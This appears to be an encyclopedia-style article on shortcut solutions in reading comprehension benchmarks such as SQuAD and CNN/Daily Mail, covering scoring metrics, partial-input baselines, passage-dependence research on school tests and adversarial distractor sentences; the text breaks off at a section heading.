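# Shortcut solutions in reading comprehension benchmarks

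## Reading comprehension benchmarks, how they are scored, and what a shortcut is

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a text. A benchmark for the task is a fixed collection of texts and questions with known answers. Researchers score each system's answers and compare systems by their scores. The format copies school comprehension tests, partly for the same reasons. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) notes that such tests can be graded objectively and may measure a range of abilities, from basic understanding to inference.

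The score is informative only if answering correctly requires reading. Since 2016, researchers have found many ways to answer correctly with no reading, or with much less than the designers intended, and they call these shortcuts. Showing that shortcuts exist has been easier than measuring how much they inflate scores. That measurement depends a good deal on how the benchmarks are built and how the answers are scored.

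### Passages, questions and answers

*English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021) surveys 60 datasets, each made of passages, questions and answers. The passage, or context, is the text the system has to answer from, and it may be a paragraph, a news story or several documents. Some datasets specialise in multi-hop questions, which are written to require linking facts from two or more paragraphs. The datasets also differ in the form of the answer.

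The answer to an extractive question is a span, a run of words copied from the passage. In an example Dzendzik and colleagues take from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the passage mentions that Rivera had been a linebacker with the Chicago Bears in Super Bowl XX. The question is which team he played for in that game, and the system has to mark the words "Chicago Bears".

A fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, question is a sentence with a gap. One dataset of clinical reports pairs a passage on the rarity of intestinal perforation in dengue with the sentence "Perforation peritonitis is a ___", and an accepted completion is "very rare complication of dengue". Programs can make such questions by deleting words from existing text, so they are quick and cheap to collect, as *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021) notes. The CNN/Daily Mail corpus holds about 1.4 million of them, each made by removing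 a name from the summary points published with a news story.

Multiple-choice questions come with a list of options. MCTest, a set of 660 children's stories, has a story about Jessie Bear's birthday with the question "Who was having a birthday?" and the options Jessie Bear, no one, Lion and Tiger. Yes/no questions are similar, but the only options are yes and no.

In a free-text question, the system must write its own answer. One question in NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about books and films, is what the students are doing when the characters Mark and Nora drive up. The reference answer is "Protesting", and the dataset does not link it to any position in the passage.

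How a benchmark is scored depends largely on its format. *A Survey on Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) lists accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, for the fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice datasets it covers, and exact match and F1 for extractive datasets.

### How SQuAD became the standard test

In 2016, the reading comprehension datasets that people had written by hand, such as MCTest with its 2,640 questions, were too small to train the neural networks of the time. The large datasets consisted of automatically generated fill-in-the-blank questions that did not much resemble real ones. To build a dataset that was both large and of high quality, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to write the questions for *SQuAD*.

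SQuAD uses paragraphs from 536 articles, drawn at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest on a measure of how other pages link to them. It kept only paragraphs of at least 500 characters, 23,215 in all. Workers saw one paragraph at a time and had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it and highlight each answer in the text. The instructions encouraged them to ask hard questions in their own words, and the interface prevented them from copying and pasting from the paragraph. They produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Other workers then gave at least two more answers to each question set aside for evaluation, so that a system's answer could match any of several references.

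The workers could see the paragraph while they wrote their questions. This matters for shortcuts because only the instructions kept them from lightly rewording a single sentence as a question. Trischler and colleagues, who built the similar NewsQA dataset soon afterwards, showed their question writers only the headline and summary points of each article to prevent such rewordings.

SQuAD became the standard partly because of its size, but also because answer spans are easy to mark automatically and the first systems left plenty of room for improvement. The team's own statistical model reached an F1 of 51.0%, against 86.8% for people. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, cites an older principle that a useful test must be neither too easy nor too hard for current technology, because nobody learns anything if all systems do well or all do badly. SQuAD also had a public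 contest, in which competitors submitted their code and the organisers ran it on a test set that they never released. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, counted over 17 industry and academic teams within the first year, and another 162 teams from a single Stanford course.

Systems quickly caught up with human performance, which Stanford University's leaderboard puts at 82.3 exact match and 91.2 F1 on version 1.1 of the dataset. An entry from Microsoft Research Asia was above both figures in September 2018, and by July 2021 the top entry had scored 90.6 and 95.7. Version 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that cannot be answered from the paragraph. Workers wrote these to resemble answerable questions, and a system must recognise them and abstain.

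Researchers still use SQuAD. *SAGE-QA* (2026) presents a method for evaluating question answering on SQuAD 2.0, and *No Mean Feat* (2025) uses six reading comprehension datasets, including the original SQuAD, to test methods that compress a model's input.

### Exact match and F1

Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Before either comparison the official scoring script, a copy of which Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and datasets) keeps online, converts both answers to lower case and strips out punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then counts the words that the two answers share and computes

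- precision = shared words ÷ words in the system's answer
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the highest score. It then averages the scores over all questions, counting unanswered questions as zero.

The first question in the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face is "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" The reference answer is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". If a system answers "Bernadette Soubirous", both of its words are in the reference, so precision is 1. It has two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, and exact match is 0, although the answer is correct.

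| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Bernadette Soubirous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bernadette Soubirous | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The Virgin Mary appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous | 3/7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Saint Bernard | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0 |

A correct answer written as a full sentence scores only 0.2 higher than the name of the wrong saint. These scoring errors average out well enough when every system copies short spans, as the early ones did, but they grow when a system writes answers in its own words.

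Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, measured how well automatic scores agree with human judgement for eight language models on four datasets. Two of the team judged 1,288 answers by hand. The average correlation with their judgements was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best of three language models used as judges reached 0.85. Many researchers now report a language model judge's score beside the older measures, as *ScalableRAG* (2026) does. A benchmark score can therefore understate a system's ability as well as overstate it, and both errors can be present at once.

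The same caution applies to the human scores. Rajpurkar and colleagues obtained theirs by treating one worker's answer as the prediction and the others as references. Most of the mismatches were about where the answer should start or end, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". The human score therefore largely measures how well people agree on answer boundaries, and a system that beats it does not necessarily understand the text better than they do.

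### Shortcuts

In reading comprehension, a shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without the reading or reasoning the question was meant to test. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, give an example from SQuAD. A geology paragraph includes a sentence saying roughly that finding the key bed may help determine whether a fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault. The question is roughly "finding what helps to determine the type of fault?" A program could pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question, copy whatever follows "finding", and be right without understanding what a fault is.

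The idea of a shortcut applies beyond reading comprehension. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. It gives the example of two students preparing for a history exam. Alice has tried to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob has learned the chapter by rote. Bob may well do better on a multiple-choice exam about the number of elephants. The exam score does not show how each student studied, and a benchmark has the same weakness when its test questions come from the same source as its training questions.

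Whether a solution is a shortcut depends on what the question was meant to test. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A pupil who knew no geology would probably find "the key bed" much as the program does, and a teacher might accept that as reading. The intention behind SQuAD is fairly clear, however. Its builders told the workers who wrote the questions to avoid the paragraph's wording, and Rajpurkar wrote that simple string matching would often fail as a result.

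### Partial-input baselines

The usual instrument for finding shortcuts is the partial-input baseline, a model that researchers score after withholding or scrambling part of the input. A question-only model never sees the passage, a passage-only model never sees the question, and an options-only model sees nothing but the answer choices. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

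1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every example in the training set and the test set down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

If the new model does well, the designers must have unintentionally left information about the answers in the part it was given.

Some experimenters skip the retraining and give an already trained model a question with parts removed. This tests the model more than the dataset. If the model still answers correctly, it can do without the missing part, but it may fail only because it was never trained on such incomplete input.

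### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a question-only model answers half the questions in some benchmark. At least three conclusions suggest themselves, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a shortcut can answer those questions. This claim is about the dataset, and the baseline directly supports it if the score is well above chance. There is still some doubt about the kind of shortcut, since a large language model may be answering from what it learned in training (closed-book answering) rather than exploiting a quirk of the questions.

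The baseline cannot establish the stronger conclusion that a particular model, given the passage as well, answers by the shortcut, because the baseline is a different model. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, make this point for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They imagine teaching a person from examples that contain giveaway cues. If the context is hidden, the person has to rely on the cues, but if it is shown, the person may still learn to do the task properly. They therefore treat a high partial-input score as a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the context. Finding out whether it does requires testing the model itself, for example by editing the passage so that the right answer changes but the cue stays, and checking whether the model's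 answer changes too.

The strongest conclusion, that the benchmark score overstates the model's ability to read, does not follow even from proof that the model uses the shortcut. The model may use the shortcut on questions it could also have answered by reading. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions the full model gets 80 right and the question-only model gets 50 right, all of them among the 80. The number the full model could have answered by reading is between 30 and 80, depending on how many of those 50 it could have answered without the shortcut. If it could have answered all 50, its score of 80 is fair. Finding the exact number requires new questions of the same difficulty on which the shortcut fails.

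### Chance level and answer format

A partial-input score is only informative when compared with the score from guessing, which depends on the question format. A random guess is right 25% of the time on four-option questions, as in MCTest, and 50% of the time on yes/no questions. But if 60% of the yes/no answers are "yes", a program that always says "yes" scores 60%, so the fair comparison is with that program, called the majority-class baseline. In CNN/Daily Mail, the candidate answers are the names in the article, so the chance of guessing correctly varies by article.

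Random guessing scores close to zero on extractive questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that choosing a phrase from the passage at random scored 1.3% exact match and 4.3% F1 on the SQuAD test set. F1 is higher because a wrong phrase often shares a word with the right one. A partial-input score of 30% would be barely above the 25% expected by chance on a four-option test, but more than twenty times the chance score for exact match on SQuAD.

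The test format also determines which baselines are possible. An options-only model can be run only on multiple-choice tests. A question-only model can still choose among the options on a multiple-choice test, but on an extractive test it lacks the passage it would copy the answer from, so the experimenter must either supply substitute text or let the model generate its own answer. Question-only scores from the two formats are therefore not directly comparable.

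A partial-input baseline that scores near chance does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately absurd dataset. They take sentence pairs for natural language inference, copy each pair three times, give each copy a different one of the three possible labels, and replace the first sentence with the label itself. A model given only the second sentence cannot beat chance, because each sentence appears three times with three different labels. With both sentences, a model can score 100% without any inference by copying the label from the first sentence, which the baseline never receives.

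## Early warnings, from school reading tests to 2017

Long before anyone built a reading benchmark for machines, specialists in school testing worried that people could answer reading questions without the passage. They call the degree to which people need the passage "passage dependence" and measure it by giving people only the questions and answer choices. *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension* (Liang, 2019) reviews this research, which began in the 1930s.

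### Pupils who answered without the passage

In 1964 Preston gave 128 college freshmen 30 questions with five options each and no passages. They averaged 8.34 correct answers, compared with the 6 expected from random guessing. Tuinman ran the largest study, published in 1973–74, in which 9,451 pupils in the fourth, fifth and sixth grades took five major standardised tests with and without the passages. Without the passages, the pupils' averages ranged from 32% to 50% correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing. If pupils guessed blindly whenever they couldn't work out an answer, they worked out about 9% of the answers at the bottom of that range and a third at the top.

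Tuinman also proposed an index for individual questions:

- passage dependence index = 1 − (share correct without the passage ÷ share correct with it)

If 80% of pupils answer a question correctly with the passage and 40% without it, the index is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A question that pupils answer equally well either way has an index of 0. Even an ideal four-option question, which every pupil with the passage answers correctly, has an index of only 0.75, because a quarter of the pupils without the passage will guess right.

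The best-known dispute concerned the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues reported two experiments with 197 college students, who scored well above chance on SAT reading questions without the passages. Students who did well without the passages tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading task depended substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages. In 1999, Katz and two co-authors repeated the study with the revised SAT in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* and judged more than 60% of its reading questions to be flawed.

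The test's makers did not dispute that students could beat chance without the passages, but they disagreed with critics about what this meant. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave verbally able students in eight secondary schools the questions without the passages, then asked how they had chosen their answers. The students most often said they had looked for answers consistent with the other questions or had reconstructed the missing passage's theme from the whole set. Both strategies involve much verbal reasoning, which a college entrance exam might reasonably reward. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, reanalysed several of the critical studies and examined how the other questions in a set help people guess. Katz's team had already replied, in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*,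 to an earlier commentary by Freedle and Kostin. Clues from neighbouring questions cannot be the whole explanation, because students also beat chance in a 1991 experiment, described by Liang, in which Katz and two colleagues gave 126 undergraduates SAT main-idea questions in a shuffled order that removed such clues.

Education Week (1994) reported that Powers and Wilson compared 350 students who answered the questions without the passages with 10,000 others who had the passages. The students with the passages did better, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. This comparison probably understates how much the passages helped, because Powers and Wilson had picked verbally able students for the group without them.

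The clearest evidence that such questions distort scores comes from a 2006 study by Keenan and Betjemann, which Liang also reviews. Without seeing the passages, undergraduates answered 86% of the questions on the Gray Oral Reading Test at above-chance rates. Children with a reading disability did as well as other children on the questions that could be answered without the passage, but worse on those that required it. A test made up mostly of questions that don't require the passage would therefore miss many of the children it was meant to identify.

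Not every reading test has the problem to the same degree. In 2012 Sparfeldt and colleagues gave 764 fourth graders questions from an international reading test in three versions: complete, without the text, and with only the answer choices. Pupils who saw only the choices never beat chance. Those who also saw the questions beat chance on an informational text but not on two stories. In *Passage Dependence in Standardized Reading Comprehension*, Cheng and Gao (2002) found that students' scores on China's College English Test fell significantly when the passages were missing. Liang contrasts this result with the American ones, but the two are compatible. Scores can fall sharply without the passage and still be above chance, so a significant fall does not show that the questions are free of shortcuts.

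These experiments resemble the question-only baselines later used on machines, except that nobody trained the pupils on questions without passages. The closest anyone came was when Katz and colleagues coached some students for 15 minutes, which made no significant difference. Pupils may well have scored higher with practice. Such checks never became routine. A recent preprint, *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests*, notes that test developers have still not universally adopted them.

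### Sorting the CNN/Daily Mail questions by hand

CNN/Daily Mail was the first large machine benchmark to be examined in a comparable way. Its questions are summary points from news stories with one name removed. The DeepMind team that built it, led by Hermann, tried to block one shortcut, which was using general knowledge of who had done what to fill the gap. They replaced every person, place and organisation in the story and the question with a numbered marker. An average story has about 26 of these entities, so a blind guess is right roughly 4% of the time.

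Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, suspected that the published baselines were too weak to show how easy the task was. They built a conventional classifier that scores each entity in the story on eight kinds of feature:

1. whether the entity occurs in the story
2. whether it occurs in the question
3. how often it occurs in the story
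4. where it first occurs
5. whether the one or two words on either side of it match the words around the gap in the question
6. how close the question's words are to it, on average
7. whether it shares a sentence with another entity or a verb from the question
8. whether it has the same grammatical relation to some word as the gap has

None of these features requires combining information from different sentences. The classifier got 67.9% of the CNN test questions right and 68.3% of the Daily Mail ones. On CNN it beat the best neural network from Hermann's team (63.8%) and the best single network from another group (66.8%). On Daily Mail it scored slightly below the best network from Hermann's team (69.0%). The classifier relied heavily on its fifth feature, local word matching. Removing that feature lowered accuracy on the CNN development set (questions set aside for tuning) from 67.1% to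 60.5%, the largest drop from removing any one feature.

Chen and colleagues also built a neural network, a simplified version of one of Hermann's. It weights each word of the story by its relevance to the question and picks the entity that best fits the weighted result. It reached 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on Daily Mail, which the team argued was close to the highest score anyone could expect. They based this on a hand analysis of 100 random CNN questions from the development set. They put each question in the easiest category that fit, then checked which questions each system had answered correctly.

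| Category | Questions | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: the words around the gap also surround the answer in the story | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase: exactly one sentence of the story rewords the question | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue: no full match, but some overlapping words or ideas | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences needed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference errors in the data | 8 | 4 | 3 |
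| Ambiguous or very hard, even for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

Only two of the 100 sampled questions needed more than one sentence. The true share could be as high as about 7%, which is still far less than Hermann's team had suggested. The stories average about 30 sentences, so most of the answerable questions required finding one relevant sentence and reading the answer off it.

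Another 25 questions were effectively unanswerable, eight of them because of coreference errors. The program that assigned the markers sometimes failed to recognise that two expressions referred to the same organisation, and gave it two different numbers. In one example, the question says that a rapper cancelled a show for one entity and the story says that he cancelled it for another, but both markers stand for the same fraternity. A system that understood the story perfectly could still fail such questions. CNN scores therefore understate ability on a quarter of the questions, and the remaining questions test less than the format suggests.

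Not all 73 of the single-sentence questions should be called shortcuts, because recognising that a sentence rewords the question is part of reading. The neural network was clearly better at this than the classifier. It answered 39 of the 41 paraphrase questions correctly, against 32 for the classifier. The sample does show that a high score on CNN is no evidence that a system can follow a whole story. The hand analysis does not show how many questions a model could answer from the question alone or the story alone, which later researchers measured directly.

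### FastQA and the context/type heuristic

SQuAD's questions were written by people who had been told to avoid the paragraph's wording, so it was not obvious that such simple methods would work on SQuAD. By the end of 2016, teams were competing on it with increasingly elaborate neural networks, most of which had a component for comparing each word of the question with each word of the passage. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, pointed out that few of these teams had compared their systems with a simple neural baseline. They proposed one based on a rule they call the context/type matching heuristic.

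Their example is a question about when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage says that building went on in many palaces and churches. A later sentence lists Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). To a person, answering seems to require linking the two sentences, since only the first says that the subject is building. The heuristic needs no such link:

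1. Take the expected type of answer from the question word. "When" asks for a time.
2. Find the spans of that type in the passage. There are three, the three pairs of dates.
3. Choose the one closest to important words from the question. "St. Kazimierz Church" stands right beside 1688–1692.

Step 1 uses only the first words of the question, and a later experiment tested how well a model can do with those words alone.

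Weissenborn and colleagues first built a model that follows the heuristic almost literally. For every span of up to ten words, the model computes a type score, which measures how well the span fits the kind of answer requested, and a context score, which measures how many question words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. It picks the span with the highest sum of the two scores. Apart from these windows, the model ignores word order. It scored 56.2 F1 on the SQuAD development set, compared with 51.0 for the statistical model built by SQuAD's creators.

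FastQA, their main system, replaces the explicit scores with a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time and carries information forward. Along with each passage word, the network receives two extra numbers. The first is 1 if the word also appears in the question and 0 otherwise. The second is a graded version that also counts related words and gives more weight to question words that are rare in the passage. The network scored 58.2 F1 without these numbers, 71.8 with the first alone and 74.9 with both. Adding information about how words are spelled raised the score to 76.3.

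On SQuAD's hidden test set, FastQA scored about as well as the leading single models of December 2016:

| System | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (SQuAD's builders) | 51.0 | 40.4 |
| Match-LSTM | 73.7 | 64.7 |
| Dynamic Coattention Networks | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| FastQA | 77.1 | 68.4 |
| Bidirectional Attention Flow (BiDAF) | 77.3 | 68.0 |
| r-net | 77.9 | 69.5 |
| FastQA with a word-by-word comparison component | 78.9 | 70.8 |

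The extended version in the last row gained less than two points of F1 and ran half as fast. The team compared the questions that only one of the two versions got right and found no systematic difference in question type or in the reasoning required.

The team inspected a sample of FastQA's answers by hand to find out how the model reached them. The heuristic covered about 44 of 50 correct answers, and simply applying it explained about 35 of 55 errors. In one error, on a question about the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, FastQA chose the date of the record high. The passage gives both dates, and both are of the right type and appear near the words of the question.

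The errors are better evidence that a model uses the heuristic than the correct answers are. A careful reading can lead to the same correct answer as the heuristic, but a wrong answer of exactly the kind the heuristic would give is hard to explain otherwise. Weissenborn and colleagues concluded that their model, FastQA, and probably its competitors had mostly learned the heuristic. For the competitors, this is a guess based on similar scores, which systems can reach by different methods. Their results also suggest that FastQA does more than apply the heuristic, since it scored about 20 points higher than the literal version, and that gain came from a network that takes account of word order.

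### Distracting sentences

A direct way to test whether a model relies on matching words is to add a sentence to the passage that shares words with the question but does not answer it. Jia and Liang (2017) did this with SQuAD in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. One passage says that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A version of BiDAF answered correctly. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

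Their main procedure, AddSent, builds such sentences in four steps. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the question's meaning. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Invent an answer of the same type as the real one, from a fixed list of 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
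3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowd workers correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

This leaves up to five versions of each sentence. AddSent tries all of them on the model being tested and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder procedure, AddOneSent, adds one version at random without running the model.

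Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set. Mean F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent, which appends a distracting sentence to each passage, and no model was robust to it.

| F1 | Original passage | One random sentence (AddOneSent) | Worst of up to five (AddSent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet ensemble (best on the original) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
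| Mnemonic Reader, single model (best under AddSent) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The middle column gives the fairest comparison between people and models. Human scores fell by 13 points under AddSent, largely because the procedure keeps the worst result from several attempts, and people make occasional mistakes whatever the passage contains. With one random sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost nearly 29 on average.

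The errors also follow the pattern expected from word matching. Among the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors under AddSent were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. The BiDAF ensemble (several copies of the model whose predictions are combined) was more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence when the question shared a run of four words with the original passage. Such a run appeared in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. The ensemble also did better on short questions, where changing a single word leaves little overlap between the added sentence and the question. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the ensemble's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as answering the question, so bad distractors do not explain the failures.

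This result is stronger evidence than a partial-input baseline can give, because it concerns the models themselves. They chose a sentence that resembled the question over one that answered it. But the 39-point drop does not measure how much of the original 75.4 came from a shortcut, because a model misled by the added sentence could still have answered the original question by reading. The score of 36.4 is also not an estimate of how well these models read, because the worst-case selection lowers the score of any model whose answers vary with small changes in the text.

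Another attack by Jia and Liang, AddAny, shows that a model's score can fall sharply for reasons that have little to do with reading. It appends ten words that need not form a sentence. It begins with random common words and repeatedly swaps them for other common words or words from the question, keeping whichever most reduces the model's expected score. Average F1 for four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. But the word strings were largely specific to the model they were tuned on. Those built against the BiDAF ensemble cut its F1 to 2.7, while two versions of Match-LSTM still scored 48.8 and 51.1 on them. The AddSent sentences worked nearly as well on other models as on the model used to select them, which suggests that they exploit a weakness the models shared.

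The models may also have failed simply because their training data contained no such sentences. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with automatically generated distractors. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, with almost no loss on ordinary passages. They then changed the list of invented answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end. On this modified test, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for a model with ordinary training. It had apparently learned a different shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and avoid the usual fake answers.

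Later researchers varied the distractors so that models could not learn such superficial clues. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) lists one such method, AddSent-Diverse, and counts SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions as another test of the same overconfidence. Stronger models did not immediately solve the problem. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) describes training BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, on slightly perturbed inputs, which is a general method for making models more robust. The best resulting model had the highest scores on both of Jia and Liang's test sets, but mainly because it was better on ordinary passages to begin with.

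## How many SQuAD questions one sentence can answer

In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018), Min, Zhong and colleagues examined how much of the passage a SQuAD question needs, as Chen and colleagues had done for CNN/Daily Mail. Papers on question answering have since repeated the SQuAD result, usually as the statement that over 90% of the questions need only one sentence. Min, Zhong and colleagues were looking for a faster system for long documents, not criticising SQuAD. The result mattered to them because a system can skip most of a document if each answer depends on only a sentence or two.

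### A sample of fifty questions

Min and colleagues randomly sampled 50 questions from SQuAD's development set and 50 from TriviaQA, and judged how many sentences of the text a reader needs to answer each one. TriviaQA's builders took existing trivia questions and searched for documents that might answer them. A SQuAD passage averages 5 sentences, while the Wikipedia documents for a TriviaQA question average 488.

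| Sentences needed | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45 (90%) | 28 (56%) |
| Two | 3 (6%) | 14 (28%) |
| Three or more | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |
| Not answerable from the text | 1 (2%) | 6 (12%) |

A typical question answerable from one sentence is "Where did Tesla return to in 1873?", which the passage answers with "In 1873, Tesla returned to his birthtown, Smiljan." A question about what Tesla Electric Light & Manufacturing did needs two sentences, because one gives the company's name and the next describes what "the company" installed. The unanswerable SQuAD question asks which famous English Victorian author's papers a library holds. The passage mentions Charles Dickens but does not say that he was an English Victorian author, so the reader has to know it already.

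The published figure of 92% leaves out that last question, since 45 is 92% of the 49 answerable questions and 90% of all 50. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, quote it correctly, as a share of answerable questions. "Over 90%" is true only of that share, and a sample this small leaves a wide margin around either number. One standard 95% confidence interval, Wilson's, contains every true share p that satisfies

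- |0.90 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 50)

This gives a range of 79% to 96%, or 81% to 97% for 45 out of 49. The sample could have come from a dataset in which anywhere from about 80% to 95% of questions need only one sentence.

For TriviaQA the range is 42% to 69%. Although its documents are almost 100 times as long as SQuAD's passages, 42 of the 44 answerable questions needed no more than two sentences. The other six questions were unanswerable because TriviaQA's questions were written independently of the documents paired with them. One asks which US state has the nickname "the Land of Enchantment", but its documents describe a railway in New Mexico and never mention the nickname.

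### Larger counts by hand

Three other teams have sorted SQuAD questions by the reasoning they require. All three found a larger share that needs several sentences.

| Team | SQuAD questions | Share needing more than one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 50 | 8% |
| Trischler and colleagues | 1,000 | 11.9% |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues | 192 | 13.6% |
| Sugawara and colleagues | 45 | 20% |

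Trischler and colleagues' count is the most precise, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Besides the 11.9% of questions that needed more than one sentence, they judged that 5.4% had no answer or no unique one. A single sentence can therefore answer at most 87% of the answerable questions, compared with the 92% that Min's team found.

The teams also defined multi-sentence questions differently. Rajpurkar and colleagues included any question that requires the reader to work out what a pronoun refers to. In their example, one sentence names the theatre galleries of the V&A museum and a later one begins "They hold". Sugawara and colleagues treated a subordinate clause as a separate sentence, which raises their share of multi-sentence questions, and that share comes from only 9 questions out of 45. Together, the counts suggest that one sentence is enough to answer between 80%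 and 90% of SQuAD questions. In NewsQA, whose question writers never saw the articles, 20.7% of questions need several sentences, compared with 11.9% in SQuAD under the same labelling.

### Models that read only the right sentence

Even if one sentence is enough for a person to answer a question, it may not be enough for a model. Min and colleagues tested this by cutting each passage down to the oracle sentence, the one that contains the reference answer, and then training and scoring two neural networks on those sentences alone. The networks were DCN+, which was among the best systems of the time, and the simpler S-Reader. The table gives their F1 scores, along with the scores they got when a program chose the sentences.

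| Input | DCN+, SQuAD | S-Reader, SQuAD | S-Reader, NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 83.1 | 79.9 | 63.8 |
| Oracle sentence | 85.1 | 84.3 | 75.5 |
| Fixed number of chosen sentences (one for SQuAD, three for NewsQA) | 79.2 | 78.7 | 62.3 |
| Variable number of chosen sentences | 80.6 | 79.8 | 63.2 |

Both networks scored higher with one sentence than with the whole passage, and they answered largely the same questions with either input. On SQuAD, Min and colleagues found that the full-passage and oracle-sentence models both gave an exact-match answer to 66% of questions. Only the full-passage model did so for 5%, only the oracle-sentence model for 9%, and neither for 20%. The totals, 71% for the full passage and 75% for the oracle sentence, match S-Reader's exact-match scores. The oracle-sentence model therefore answered 93% of the questions that the full-passage model got right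 (66 of every 71). On NewsQA, it answered 86% (44 of every 51).

Two separately trained networks will disagree on some questions even if they read the same text, so the 5% doesn't measure how many questions need the rest of the passage. The oracle-sentence model also gained more questions than it lost.

DCN+ still failed to match the reference exactly on 24% of questions when it had the oracle sentence. Min's team read 50 of these failures:

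- In 29, the answer was correct but its wording differed from the reference.
- In 20, the sentence did answer the question and DCN+ got it wrong.
- In one, not even the full passage answered the question.

If the first proportion holds for all the failures, DCN+ really answered about 90% of SQuAD questions correctly from one sentence.

Oddly, none of the 50 failures was due to a missing sentence. By the team's count, 8% of questions need more than one sentence. If DCN+ had failed all of those, they would make up a third of its failures, or about 17 of the 50. The sample is small, but the most likely explanation is that DCN+ often correctly answered questions that a careful reader could not have settled from one sentence.

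### What the oracle sentence gives away

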